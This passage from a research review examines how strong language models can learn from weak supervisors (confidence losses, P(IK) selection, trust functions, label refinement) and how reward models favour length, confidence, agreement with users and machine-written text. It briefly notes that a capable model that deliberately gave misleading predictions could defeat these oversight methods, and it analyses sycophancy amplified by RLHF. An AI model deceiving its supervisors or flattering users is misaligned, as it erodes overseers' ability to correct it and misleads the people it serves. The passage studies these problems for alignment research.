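Small models are an imperfect substitute for human supervisors. Language models learn to predict human writing, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than a small model's. Their pretraining text also contains many good human answers to similar questions, which may make good answers unusually easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues avoided this second problem by training image models that had never seen a label. A student trained by a supervisor with 56.6% accuracy reached 64.2%, closing 42% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels, which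 reached 74.9%.

### Letting the model overrule a label

To reduce the copying of mistakes, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss. For a yes-or-no question $x$, let $f(x)$ be the student's probability of "yes" and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The hardened prediction $\hat f(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f, f_w\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f, \hat f\,\big)$$

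where CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the two terms combine into a single one with the target

$$q = (1-\alpha)\,f_w + \alpha\,\hat f$$

Training moves $f$ towards $q$. With $\alpha = 0.75$ and a threshold of 0.5, the targets are:

| Supervisor's probability of "yes" | Student's probability | Target without the extra term | Target with it |
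|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The constant $\alpha$ is the same for every question, but the target depends on the student's own answer, so the student can agree with the supervisor on one question and disagree on the next. A student that gives its answer a probability of 0.6 gets the same target as one that gives it 0.9, and training makes the student more confident in answers that differ from the supervisor's.

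The weak labels influence the student most early in training. Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0 to its final value, 0.5 or 0.75, over the first fifth of training. When $\alpha$ is 0.25 and the student answers "yes", the target still falls below one half if the supervisor gives "yes" a probability below one third. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, no weak label can pull the target that low, so the student's answer can change only if updates on other questions shift it or the threshold moves. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the answers in each batch counted as "yes", which is practical only when there are few possible answers and their frequencies are known.

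With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student and supervisor were closer in size, it did slightly worse than plain training. Students trained with the confidence loss also copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. For large differences in size, using true labels to choose the best point to stop training would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery with plain training, but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

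The loss doesn't estimate whether the student or the supervisor is right, so it works when the student's confident answers are usually better than the supervisor's. It would fail on the new medicine guideline, because the supervisor's correct label would barely change the answer of a student that is confident in the outdated dose.

### Labelling questions that the model can already answer

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) directly estimate whether the student knows the answer. They record whether the student correctly answers each question in a dataset with true labels, then train a classifier on top of the student to predict this from the question alone. The classifier's output, P(IK), is the probability that the student knows the answer.

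On new questions without true labels, the student trains on its own answer if P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a small correction from similar questions in the same batch:

$$\text{smoothed label} = 0.9 \cdot \text{weak label} + 0.1 \cdot \text{weighted average of the batch's labels}$$

The average gives more weight to questions that the student represents similarly. Because the weak label keeps at least 90% of the weight, smoothing can reverse only labels that were already close to one half. A weak label of 0.45 rises to 0.505 if all its neighbours are labelled 1, while a weak label of 0.3 rises only to 0.37.

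Lang and colleagues used a supervisor with 1.8 billion parameters and a student with 14 billion. They trained the classifier on ARC, a set of school science questions, and tested the method on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) and questions that need common sense (CosmosQA). The table shows the share of the gap recovered:

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
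| Weak labels | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Smoothed weak labels, no classifier | 63.1% | 30.6% | 21.1% |
| Weak labels, with a classifier that does not affect them | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| Selected labels, no smoothing | 67.0% | 38.1% | 37.7% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The fourth row matters most for judging the method. In that row, the student still learned to predict P(IK) but trained on weak labels for every question. Learning to predict P(IK) alone produced most of the improvement over plain weak labels on SciQ and BoolQ, perhaps because the classifier's training uses true answers to ARC questions, which the plain method doesn't use. The choice of labels mattered more on CosmosQA. The percentages also make small differences look large. On SciQ, the supervisor and the ceiling are only 9.6 points apart, so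 the full method beats the fourth row by 0.6 points of accuracy.

The classifier did not work on every kind of question. After training on ARC, its AUROC for separating questions the model can answer from those it cannot was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On grade-school mathematics problems it was 0.48, no better than guessing. Training on those problems raised it to 0.69.

Like Hybrid Post-Training, P(IK) measures only the student, so the method can reject the student's answer in favour of a supervisor's answer that is even less likely to be right. Both P(IK) and the confidence loss reward the student for its own predictions, so if a capable model deliberately gave misleading predictions, training would reinforce them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that deception could defeat their classifier, and Ansh considers it unclear how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong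 methods work on a model that acts against its supervisors.

### Trust functions

A filter that examines the supervisor does not let the student influence its own labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trains a small network to predict whether a weak teacher's answer is right from the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer computes for the final token of the answer. The hidden state can contain evidence of an error that the answer does not show.

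The method needs true labels for some questions, but not for the ones the student will train on. The teacher answers the labelled questions, and the network learns to score correct answers near 1 and wrong ones near 0. The teacher then answers the unlabelled questions, the network scores each answer, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

The trust function's performance depended heavily on its input. On chess puzzles, its AUROC was 0.96 with the last layer and the final answer token, but 0.77 with the first layer, 0.74 with the last token of the question, and 0.77 with an average over all answer tokens. With only 100 labelled puzzles the AUROC was 0.76, and with 1,000 it was 0.84.

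For questions about world knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the function on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and filtered the answers to five others. The teachers were the smallest model in each of two families, OLMo2 and Qwen3. These are the students' average scores, with the same number of labels for every method:

| Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Reward-model filter | Trust function | True labels |
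|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 43.1% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 65.1% | 69.3% | 68.8% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 73.8% | 74.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 52.6% | 59.2% | 59.0% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69.1% | 74.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 72.0% | 78.5% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 77.3% | 83.8% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
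| Qwen3, 14 billion | 79.4% | 86.0% | 86.1% | 87.1% | 87.0% |

Trust-filtered labels did about as well as true ones, giving students 93% to 114% of the improvement that true labels gave. This percentage, called recovery, is a stricter measure than that of Burns and colleagues because it counts improvement from the untrained student's performance instead of the supervisor's. By the older measure, the largest Qwen3 student would, before any training, have closed 78% of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels. But even randomly chosen weak labels gave that student a recovery of 87%, so the filter could add little.

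For the Qwen3 students, a much simpler filter worked nearly as well as the trust function, with scores within 0.6 points. This filter gives the teacher five worked examples before each question and keeps the answers that the teacher then rates most probable. For the two larger OLMo2 students, the trust function led by 1.7 and 3.0 points.

The world-knowledge results may also be too favourable. The trust functions separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly on ARC and OpenBookQA, with AUROCs between 0.996 and 1.000, but reached only 0.78 to 0.85 on SciQ and 0.69 to 0.76 on questions about social situations. The roughly 100,000 auxiliary training questions distributed with MMLU include questions from ARC and OpenBookQA. If the researchers used that set, as its size suggests, the functions were trained on whether the teacher was right about some of the same questions they later scored.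 The comparisons also omit a student trained directly on the labelled MMLU questions, which anyone able to build the filter could train.

The evidence from mathematics is cleaner. The trust function was trained on grade-school problems, then used to filter a Gemma teacher's answers to harder ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama student learned by reinforcement learning to reach the retained answers. The student scored 45.8% before training. Training on random weak labels lowered its score to 43.0%, whereas training with the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with true labels. Qwen3 students recovered 89% to 93% with the trust function on competition problems, but random weak labels already gave them 73% to 85%. Qwen models are also known to improve at mathematics even when their rewards are uninformative.

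### A chain of teachers, and where filtering falls short

In chess, students trained on trust-filtered moves sometimes beat students trained on the same number of true labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues then used each student as the teacher of the next larger one. The table shows the share of puzzles solved by Qwen3 students:

| Training | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the smallest model | 27.0% | 33.7% | 38.1% |
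| Chain with random labels | 30.1% | 34.2% | 39.1% |
| Trust-filtered labels from the smallest model | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.1% |
| Chain with trust-filtered labels | 36.9% | 40.1% | 48.2% |
| True labels | 36.2% | 37.0% | 40.0% |

The chain's advantage over direct training grew from 1.5 points to 4.1 as the student got larger. Burns and colleagues had also found that intermediate models helped in chess, but they found only a small benefit on language tasks and none on predicting preferences. A chain of trust functions also needs true labels at every step, because each new teacher has different hidden states. It is therefore better suited to fields where true labels are plentiful than to those where nobody can check the later models.

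In other chess results, students trained on filtered labels did not always match those trained on true labels. With an OLMo2 teacher that solved 28.5% of the puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter student reached 41.2% with the trust function and 52.9% with true labels. The 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% and 54.5%. The Qwen3 teacher solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, yet its students came much closer to, or surpassed, those trained on true labels. Its training labels were probably more than 6.9% accurate. The mean squared error of its trust scores was 0.113, and if only 6.9% of the labels had been right, giving every label a score of 0.069 would have produced a smaller error, 0.064.

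A trust function trained on chess did not transfer to multiple-choice questions, where its AUROC was 0.556, close to guessing. One trained on MMLU reached 0.921. The function seems to learn how errors appear in the teacher's hidden states on one kind of task, rather than a general sign of error. Filtering advice or long explanations would therefore require training on accurate judgements of those kinds of text.

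Even with a good trust function, a developer has to decide how many labels to keep. For world knowledge, the researchers kept as many as the teacher had right, up to 2,000, which they could know only from the true labels. They also tested a rule that needs a small labelled sample. If $n$ sampled labels score above a threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is, with 90% confidence, at most

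$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{2n}}$$

In the chess test, the target was an error rate below 10%. The chosen threshold kept 474 of 3,000 sampled puzzles, which makes the second term 4.9 points, so about 5% of those labels could be wrong without missing the target. The threshold kept 16% of the unlabelled pool, and the error rate among those puzzles stayed below 10%. But the researchers considered 3,000 thresholds before choosing one, which weakens the guarantee. Correcting for that raises the second term to 10.4 points at this sample size, so even a sample with no errors would miss the target.

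### Reward models did worse than random selection

For six of the eight students in the world-knowledge experiment, filtering with a reward model gave lower scores than choosing weak labels at random. Two of the six lost half a point or less, and the other four lost between 1.2 and 2.9 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried three public reward models and verifiers and used the strongest for each benchmark, so an unlucky choice of reward model does not explain the result. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student was a clear exception, scoring 3.7 points higher with filtering than with random selection.

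The students' scores do not show whether the reward models kept more wrong labels or kept correct ones that taught the students little. One likely cause is that the teacher gave only one answer to each question, so the filter had to compare scores across questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski showed that preferences between answers to the same question do not determine how scores compare across questions.

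The comparison with trust functions is less fair, because a trust function had access to the teacher's hidden states and was also trained on labelled multiple-choice questions from MMLU, while the reward models were used off the shelf. Training a verifier on the same labels, with only the question and answer as input, would show how much the hidden states add.

In mathematics, a specialised reward model with 72 billion parameters did much better. When it filtered the labels from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher, the 4-billion-parameter student reached 23.3%, compared with 22.0% for the trust function and 22.9% for true labels. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, an 8-billion-parameter student reached 27.5% with the reward model and 27.9% with the trust function. Reward models can therefore be good filters, but this one was 42 times as large as the first teacher and 18 times as large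 as its student, and a developer who has such a model no longer depends on a weak supervisor.

### Easy examples and what they leave out

Filtered labels can match true ones partly because the two sets contain different questions. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the puzzles the trust function had selected but replaced the teacher's moves with the true ones. The largest student then scored 43.6%, compared with 44.1% for the teacher's moves on the same puzzles and 39.9% for true labels on randomly chosen puzzles. Most of the advantage therefore came from the choice of puzzles. A developer with true labels could choose puzzles too, so the result does not mean that weak labels are better than true ones.

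The remaining half point may come from mistakes in the dataset. The teacher's move differed from the true label on 4.7% of the selected puzzles, and a chess engine often rated the teacher's move higher than the labeled one.

The selected puzzles were easier than average. To test whether this explained the gain, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. The easier mix raised the 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 22.1% to 24.8%, most of the way to the trust function's 25.4%. It lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 38.1% to 35.9%, so an easier mix alone does not explain the larger student's gain. Correct labels alone explain little of that gain either, since true labels on random puzzles raised the score only to 39.9%. The trust function may select puzzles that are useful in some other way. The researchers found that the gradients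 of the selected puzzles pointed in more similar directions than those of random ones, but they did not test whether this caused the gain.

The preference for easy examples was stronger in mathematics. With the smallest Qwen3 teacher, the two easiest difficulty levels made up 25% of the available problems but 83% of those selected. The two hardest levels made up 67% of the available problems but only 12% of the selection, or 51 answers, of which ten were right. So the filter removed most hard problems and was least reliable on the hard ones it kept.

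Whether this matters depends on how far a student can generalise from easy problems. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with true labels. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without training. On some language tasks, however, large models often did well after training only on easy examples. The chess scores for trust functions are averages over all test puzzles, so they could hide a lack of progress on the hardest ones. In alignment, a weak supervisor most needs the model to be right on the hardest problems.

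In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to judge single steps of reasoning about biology, using labels from several automated supervisors. They sort the steps into four groups by whether the supervisors agree on the step itself and whether they agree on similar steps. They then deliberately mix the groups, choosing training examples so that each group supplies close to a quarter of the steps. They do this because, in their view, steps on which all the supervisors agree are often trivial, while steps with no agreement are mostly noise. Supervisors can also share a mistake, so even labels in the most trusted group may be wrong.

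### Can refinement remove a supervisor's bias?

A developer can ask the strong model to improve weak labels instead of discarding them. In label refinement, the strong model reads some of the supervisor's answers as examples, writes new answers, and then trains on those. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither label refinement nor training directly on weak labels can fully remove a systematic bias.

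They assume that a model answers in one of several manners, or concepts $k$, such as a careful or a careless one. Alignment changes how often the model uses each concept but not what it writes within one. Let $q(k' \mid x)$ be how often the ideal model would use concept $k'$, and $P(k \mid x, k')$ the probability that the strong model infers concept $k$ from weak answers written under $k'$. The refined answers then use concept $k$ with probability

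$$\hat q(k \mid x) = \sum_{k'} q(k' \mid x)\, P(k \mid x, k')$$

Suppose the ideal model is always careful, and that careful answers are right 95% of the time and careless ones 60%. If the strong model recognises the careful concept 90% of the time, its refined answers are right in $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 91.5\%$ of cases. Refining answers to more questions does not close the gap to 95%, because each new label has the same chance of following the wrong concept.

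The size of this error depends on how many weak answers the strong model reads at once. In the version of the theory with several examples per prompt, the evidence from each example multiplies. If both concepts start out equally likely and each weak answer makes the careful one three times as likely as the careless one, the careful concept has a probability of 75% after one example and 99.6% after five. The error never reaches zero, but it can become too small to matter. If the supervisor's bias makes the answers look careless by the same ratio, the careful concept's probability falls to 0.4% after five examples, and more examples lower it further.

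Somerstep and colleagues propose an alternative that avoids this error in their model. It identifies the strong model's concepts, finds the one that best matches the weak answers, and trains on the strong model's own answers from that concept. They tried a simple version by teaching GPT-4o-mini a persona from weaker models' answers. Training on the weak answers made the model less accurate. Refinement preserved accuracy but transferred the persona only partly, while the alternative preserved accuracy and transferred the persona. However, a persona is easy to tell apart from the model's usual style. The method requires the supervisor's bias to be small compared with the distance between concepts. If careful answers lie at 0 on some scale and careless ones at 4, the method picks the right concept when the supervisor's careful answers are shifted to 1, but the wrong one when they are shifted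 to 3.

The assumption that the strong model already contains the right behaviour is also doubtful for new facts. A model whose pretraining data ended before the medicine guideline was published has no concept that includes the new dose. Neither refinement nor the alternative could recover that dose, even though the supervisor's label states it.

The proof about training on weak labels applies as the data grows without limit, when a model fits the supervisor's bias exactly. Real fine-tuning stops much earlier, which is one reason students in the experiments did better than their supervisors. But Burns and colleagues saw students of much weaker supervisors improve and then get worse within a single pass through the data, so the problem the proof describes can appear quite early in practice.

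Trust functions fall outside the theory because they use true labels from similar questions, which the theory does not allow. They also benefit when the supervisor's errors affect only some answers, since a filter needs some good labels to keep. A supervisor who always rates flattering answers too highly leaves no good labels for the filter to keep. If the same person also judged the examples used to train the trust function, the function would learn to trust the flattering answers most.

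## Which biases does a reward model bring when it judges the supervisor?

A reward model may give higher scores to answers that are longer, sound more confident, agree with the user or resemble a language model's writing. When a developer compares the scores of the supervisor's answer and the model's own answers, this bias cancels only if both sides share the favored feature. Often only one side has it when the supervisor is a person, so a human answer that is clearly better can score lower than the model's answers and have a negative estimated gap.

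### How bias enters the estimated gap

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality $r(x,y)$ plus a bias $b(x,y)$ and some noise. The estimated gap is then

$$\hat g(x) = g(x) + b(x, y_s) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,b(x,y)\,] + \eta$$

where $g$ is the true gap and $\eta$ is the combined noise of the scores. A bias shared by every answer to a prompt cancels. If the reward model overrates only the model's style, the two bias terms cancel when the supervisor writes in that style too, but not when the supervisor is a person who writes differently.

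For example, suppose a human answer is truly 1.0 better than the model's average, but the reward model scores the model's answers 1.4 too high because of their style. The estimated gap is then −0.4 on average. If the noise in that estimate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gate that rejects answers with a negative estimated gap would reject this one with probability $\Phi(0.4/0.5)$, or about 79%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. Without the bias, the probability would be $\Phi(-1.0/0.5)$, or about 2%.

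Reducing the noise makes this worse. If the developer scores enough answers to halve the noise, the gate rejects the human answer 95% of the time, because the estimate has the wrong sign more often.

The bias also distorts the choice between supervisors. Suppose the dataset contains answers from another language model that writes in the favoured style, and one of them is only 0.2 better than the trained model's average. The bias cancels in this comparison, so the gate accepts that answer 66% of the time, while it accepts the human answer that is 1.0 better only 21% of the time. Replacing the gate with the weights $\exp(\hat g/\beta)$ reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With $\beta = 1$ and no noise, the human answer gets a weight of 0.67 instead of the 2.72 it would get without the bias.

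### Length, confidence and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four of the strongest available reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. To isolate the effect of length, they paired wrong answers to grade-school math problems with correct answers in two versions, one averaging 171 words and one padded to 477. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model picked the shorter correct answer no more often than chance, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

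To test for a bias towards confidence, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the unhedged one, although a wrong answer does less harm when hedged.

The agreement test added a suggested answer to the user's question and used only questions that the reward model judged correctly without a suggestion. The last column below comes from a separate test, in which each answer ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. It shows how well the confidence level that the reward model favoured tracked whether the model could identify the correct answer, with 1 being perfect.

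| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's correct answer | Confidence tracks correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% | 0.07 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 24% | 96% | 0.18 |
| AllenAI-Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% | 0.35 |

These biases can add up. Suppose a user asks about a medicine and mentions an outdated dose. A doctor corrects it and adds that the correct dose may not apply to every patient, while the model confidently confirms the user's figure. The agreement bias and the confidence bias then both lower the estimated gap of the doctor's answer.

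Formatting has a large effect as well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested three reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. One model, FsfairX, was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. The other two were almost equally accurate in both cases, so length bias is avoidable. But all three did poorly on RM-Bench, which varies the style of the answers. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, was right 92.8% of the time when the better answer had the more elaborate style and 52.4%, close to guessing, when the worse answer did.

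People like some of these features too, so a model's preference for them is a bias only where it is stronger than people's. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared model judges with people on 30 pairs of answers, each with one answer formatted in markdown (headings, lists and bold text) and one in plain prose. Gemini Pro, prompted to act as a judge, chose markdown 97% of the time, while the upper estimate for people was 70%. Only two people took part, one of them the paper's first author, but four of the five model judges clearly favored markdown more than they did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), preference models disagreed with the majority of human raters on 39.4% of answer pairs constructed to differ in one suspect feature, such as verbosity.

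### Tests that compare human and model writing

Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that a reward model can detect machine-written text. With no further training, a small public reward model scored a random GPT-4 story above a random human one 92.8% of the time. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages are about two standard deviations apart. Three other reward models also scored model-written stories higher. The difference was smaller for biomedical text, where the human writers were experts. The human stories came from an online forum, so GPT-4's may have scored higher because they were better.

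Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, therefore asked people to rate the stories as well. They used 100 human stories from the same kind of source and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither the people nor the judge, a large open-source language model, knew who had written what. These are some of the average ratings, out of 5:

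| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model judge, human stories | Model judge, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People found a significant difference on only two of 11 scales, both in favour of the AI stories. The judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11, and on six scales it gave every AI story a 5. No human story could have a positive estimated gap on those six scales, because 5 is the maximum score. The study used only one judge, and another might use the scale differently.

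Human teaching assistants are closer to the supervisors in alignment training. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) found that language models rated their own feedback to students higher than human experts did, and rated teaching assistants' feedback lower than the experts did. Both bias terms in the estimated gap then disfavor the human supervisor.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of reward models. Its benchmark has 1,133 sets of four stories, and the task is to pick the one that people prefer. Of eight existing reward models, four did worse than the 25% expected from guessing, and the best reached 49.7%. Reward models were significantly less accurate when the preferred story was human-written and the other three were machine-written than when all four were machine-written. A bias towards machine-written stories would produce this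 gap, but the sets with a human story may also just be harder. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it has no sets in which the human story is worse.

### Is it a taste for model writing or for one model's writing?

The evidence suggests that choosing a reward model from a different family than the supervisor's would not be enough to avoid this bias, because reward models may also favour text from other families of language models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), language models chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model, and mostly chose the model's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed later data from this project, in which the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them.

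All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people did so only 36% of the time. The models and people differ by about 1.8 to 3.5 points in Bradley–Terry terms, so the bias of 1.4 in the example above is not extreme. On average, the models chose machine-written text 78% of the time for products, but 61% for research abstracts and 63% for films.

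Żatuchin then tested whether models chose their own text more often than the shared preference would predict. They did so by 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and the data suggest that the true difference is unlikely to exceed about four points. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

Other studies do find a smaller preference for particular model families. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models rank answers from the language model they were built on slightly higher than other reward models do. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 model-written answers, measured how likely each was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Some were negative,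 so a reward model can also penalise a family's style.

Some apparent self-preference comes from judges that cannot solve the problem they are judging. When *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for the judge's ability, measured self-preference almost disappeared on mathematics but remained significant for 7 of 11 models on a test of general knowledge.

The bias does not always favour machines. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), model judges mostly agreed with people that human summaries were better, though they leaned towards the models' summaries on coherence and conciseness. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models comparing literary passages chose the AI passage about half the time when they didn't know the authors, and about 40% of the time when it was labelled as AI-written. *ExpertGenQA* (2025) reports that a 27-billion-parameter reward model gave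 synthetic instructions much higher scores after they were rephrased to sound human. Developers therefore have to measure the bias for their particular reward model, supervisor and task rather than assume its direction.

### How raters' preferences become a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the agreement bias back to the people who label preference pairs. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $y_1$ be an answer that agrees and $y_0$ one that corrects the user. If $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the probability that raters prefer $y_1$, the bias in the labels is the average log-odds over all such mixed pairs:

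$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, $B(x)$ is therefore the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. A positive $B(x)$ then means the learned reward favours agreement on that prompt. If the raters' choices do not fit the formula exactly, this still holds as long as $B(x)$ is large compared with the error of the fit.

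$B(x)$ can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer more often than not. Suppose they choose it 60% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs and 1% of the time in the other tenth, where that answer is dangerously wrong. They choose it 54% of the time overall, but $B(x)$ is −0.09 because a few near-unanimous rejections outweigh many mild preferences.

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

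The derivation works for any property that an answer either has or lacks, including a model's writing style. If two answers are equally good and raters choose the one in the model's style 80% of the time, the log-odds are $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A reward model would therefore learn the bias in the opening example from such raters.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that reward models pick up bias from labels. They deliberately introduced gender bias into preference labels, and standard reward models largely reproduced it.

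Which bias a reward model learns depends on who the raters are. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), trained writers and language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time, while lay judges preferred the AI's. A reward model trained on the lay judges' choices would have a strong bias by the experts' standard and none by the lay judges' own. The experts' preference reversed after the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, with experts choosing the AI version 62% of the time.

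Human raters' preferences do not explain all of a reward model's biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the suspect features correlated at +0.36 with the preference models' choices but −0.12 with people's, so the models favoured features that people on average slightly disliked.

Missing comparisons could be another cause. Only pairs with one human answer and one model answer determine how the two kinds score relative to each other, but in many preference datasets language models write both answers. If a dataset has no mixed pairs, it doesn't determine the difference between human and model scores, just as it doesn't for answers to different prompts. The reward model's bias between the two then depends on how it happens to generalise.

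### A feedback loop

Training against a biased reward model can make the bias matter more over time. As the trained model moves towards the favoured style, its own answers score higher, which lowers the estimated gaps for human answers. The gate then rejects more human answers, removing examples that could have moved the model away from that style.

There is good evidence for the first step. Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to choose the best and worst of five answers to each prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these pairs with DPO. With FsfairX as the reward model, the trained model's average answer grew from 1,968 to 2,368 characters. When they subtracted a small length penalty from the scores, the average fell to 1,881, so the scores had caused the growth. Shapira and colleagues found that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement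 with false beliefs on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and reduced it on the others. The effect grew with the number of answers they chose from.

The next two steps can be calculated. Suppose the model writes in the favoured style half the time, and its answers are equally good in either style. The style earns 1.4 extra points, and the human answer, in the other style, remains truly 1.0 better. Maximising the reward with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the favoured style by $e^{1.4}$, or about 4. If each round of training starts from the previous round's model, the results are:

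| Rounds of training | Answers in the favoured style | Average estimated gap of the human answer | Chance that the gate rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | +0.30 | 27% |
| 1 | 80% | −0.12 | 60% |
| 2 | 94% | −0.32 | 74% |
| 3 | 99% | −0.38 | 78% |

The model's true quality does not change in these rounds. The rise slows because nearly all answers already have the favoured style, but a feature with no natural upper limit, such as length, could keep growing. Lee and colleagues' finding that text from aligned models scores higher than human text is consistent with this, but they did not follow a single model through training.

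The last step, in which the rejections push the model further towards the favoured style, is an inference. The table doesn't cover it because its figures come from reward maximisation alone. Tutone and colleagues warn of a self-reinforcing loop when models prepare data, judge it and train their successors, but they did not test for one. No published experiment seems to run such a gate over several rounds while people independently grade the human answers it rejects. The nearest evidence is the reward model's repeated mistakes in filtered DPO, but those mistakes kept poor answers in the dataset rather than removing good ones.

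A rising rejection rate would not show whether the reward model is biased. The gate should also reject more human answers each round if the model is really catching up with its human supervisor, and the reward model's scores could look the same in both cases. Telling the two cases apart requires judging the rejected answers with something other than the reward model.

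## How much damage can a wrong quality score do, and what limits it?

A wrong quality score usually does less damage when a developer uses it to select training data than when it serves as the reward in reinforcement learning. Selection can only choose among existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning can keep finding new answers that the score overrates. But selection can also remove a whole kind of answer from the data, which matters most when the score shares the model's faults and the removed answers would have corrected them.

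### What selection can change

If a developer keeps a fraction $p$ of a dataset, each kept example's share of the data grows by a factor of $1/p$, so the KL divergence of the new data from the old is $\log(1/p)$ nats. Keeping half the data doubles each kept example's share and gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. In that case, if 1% of the original answers have a fault that the score rewards, at most 2% of the kept answers can have it.

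Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much such a shift can change quality. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The same inequality works in the other direction, so the average can't fall by more than that either. The last column below shows the actual fall for the worst possible score, which ranks every answer backwards:

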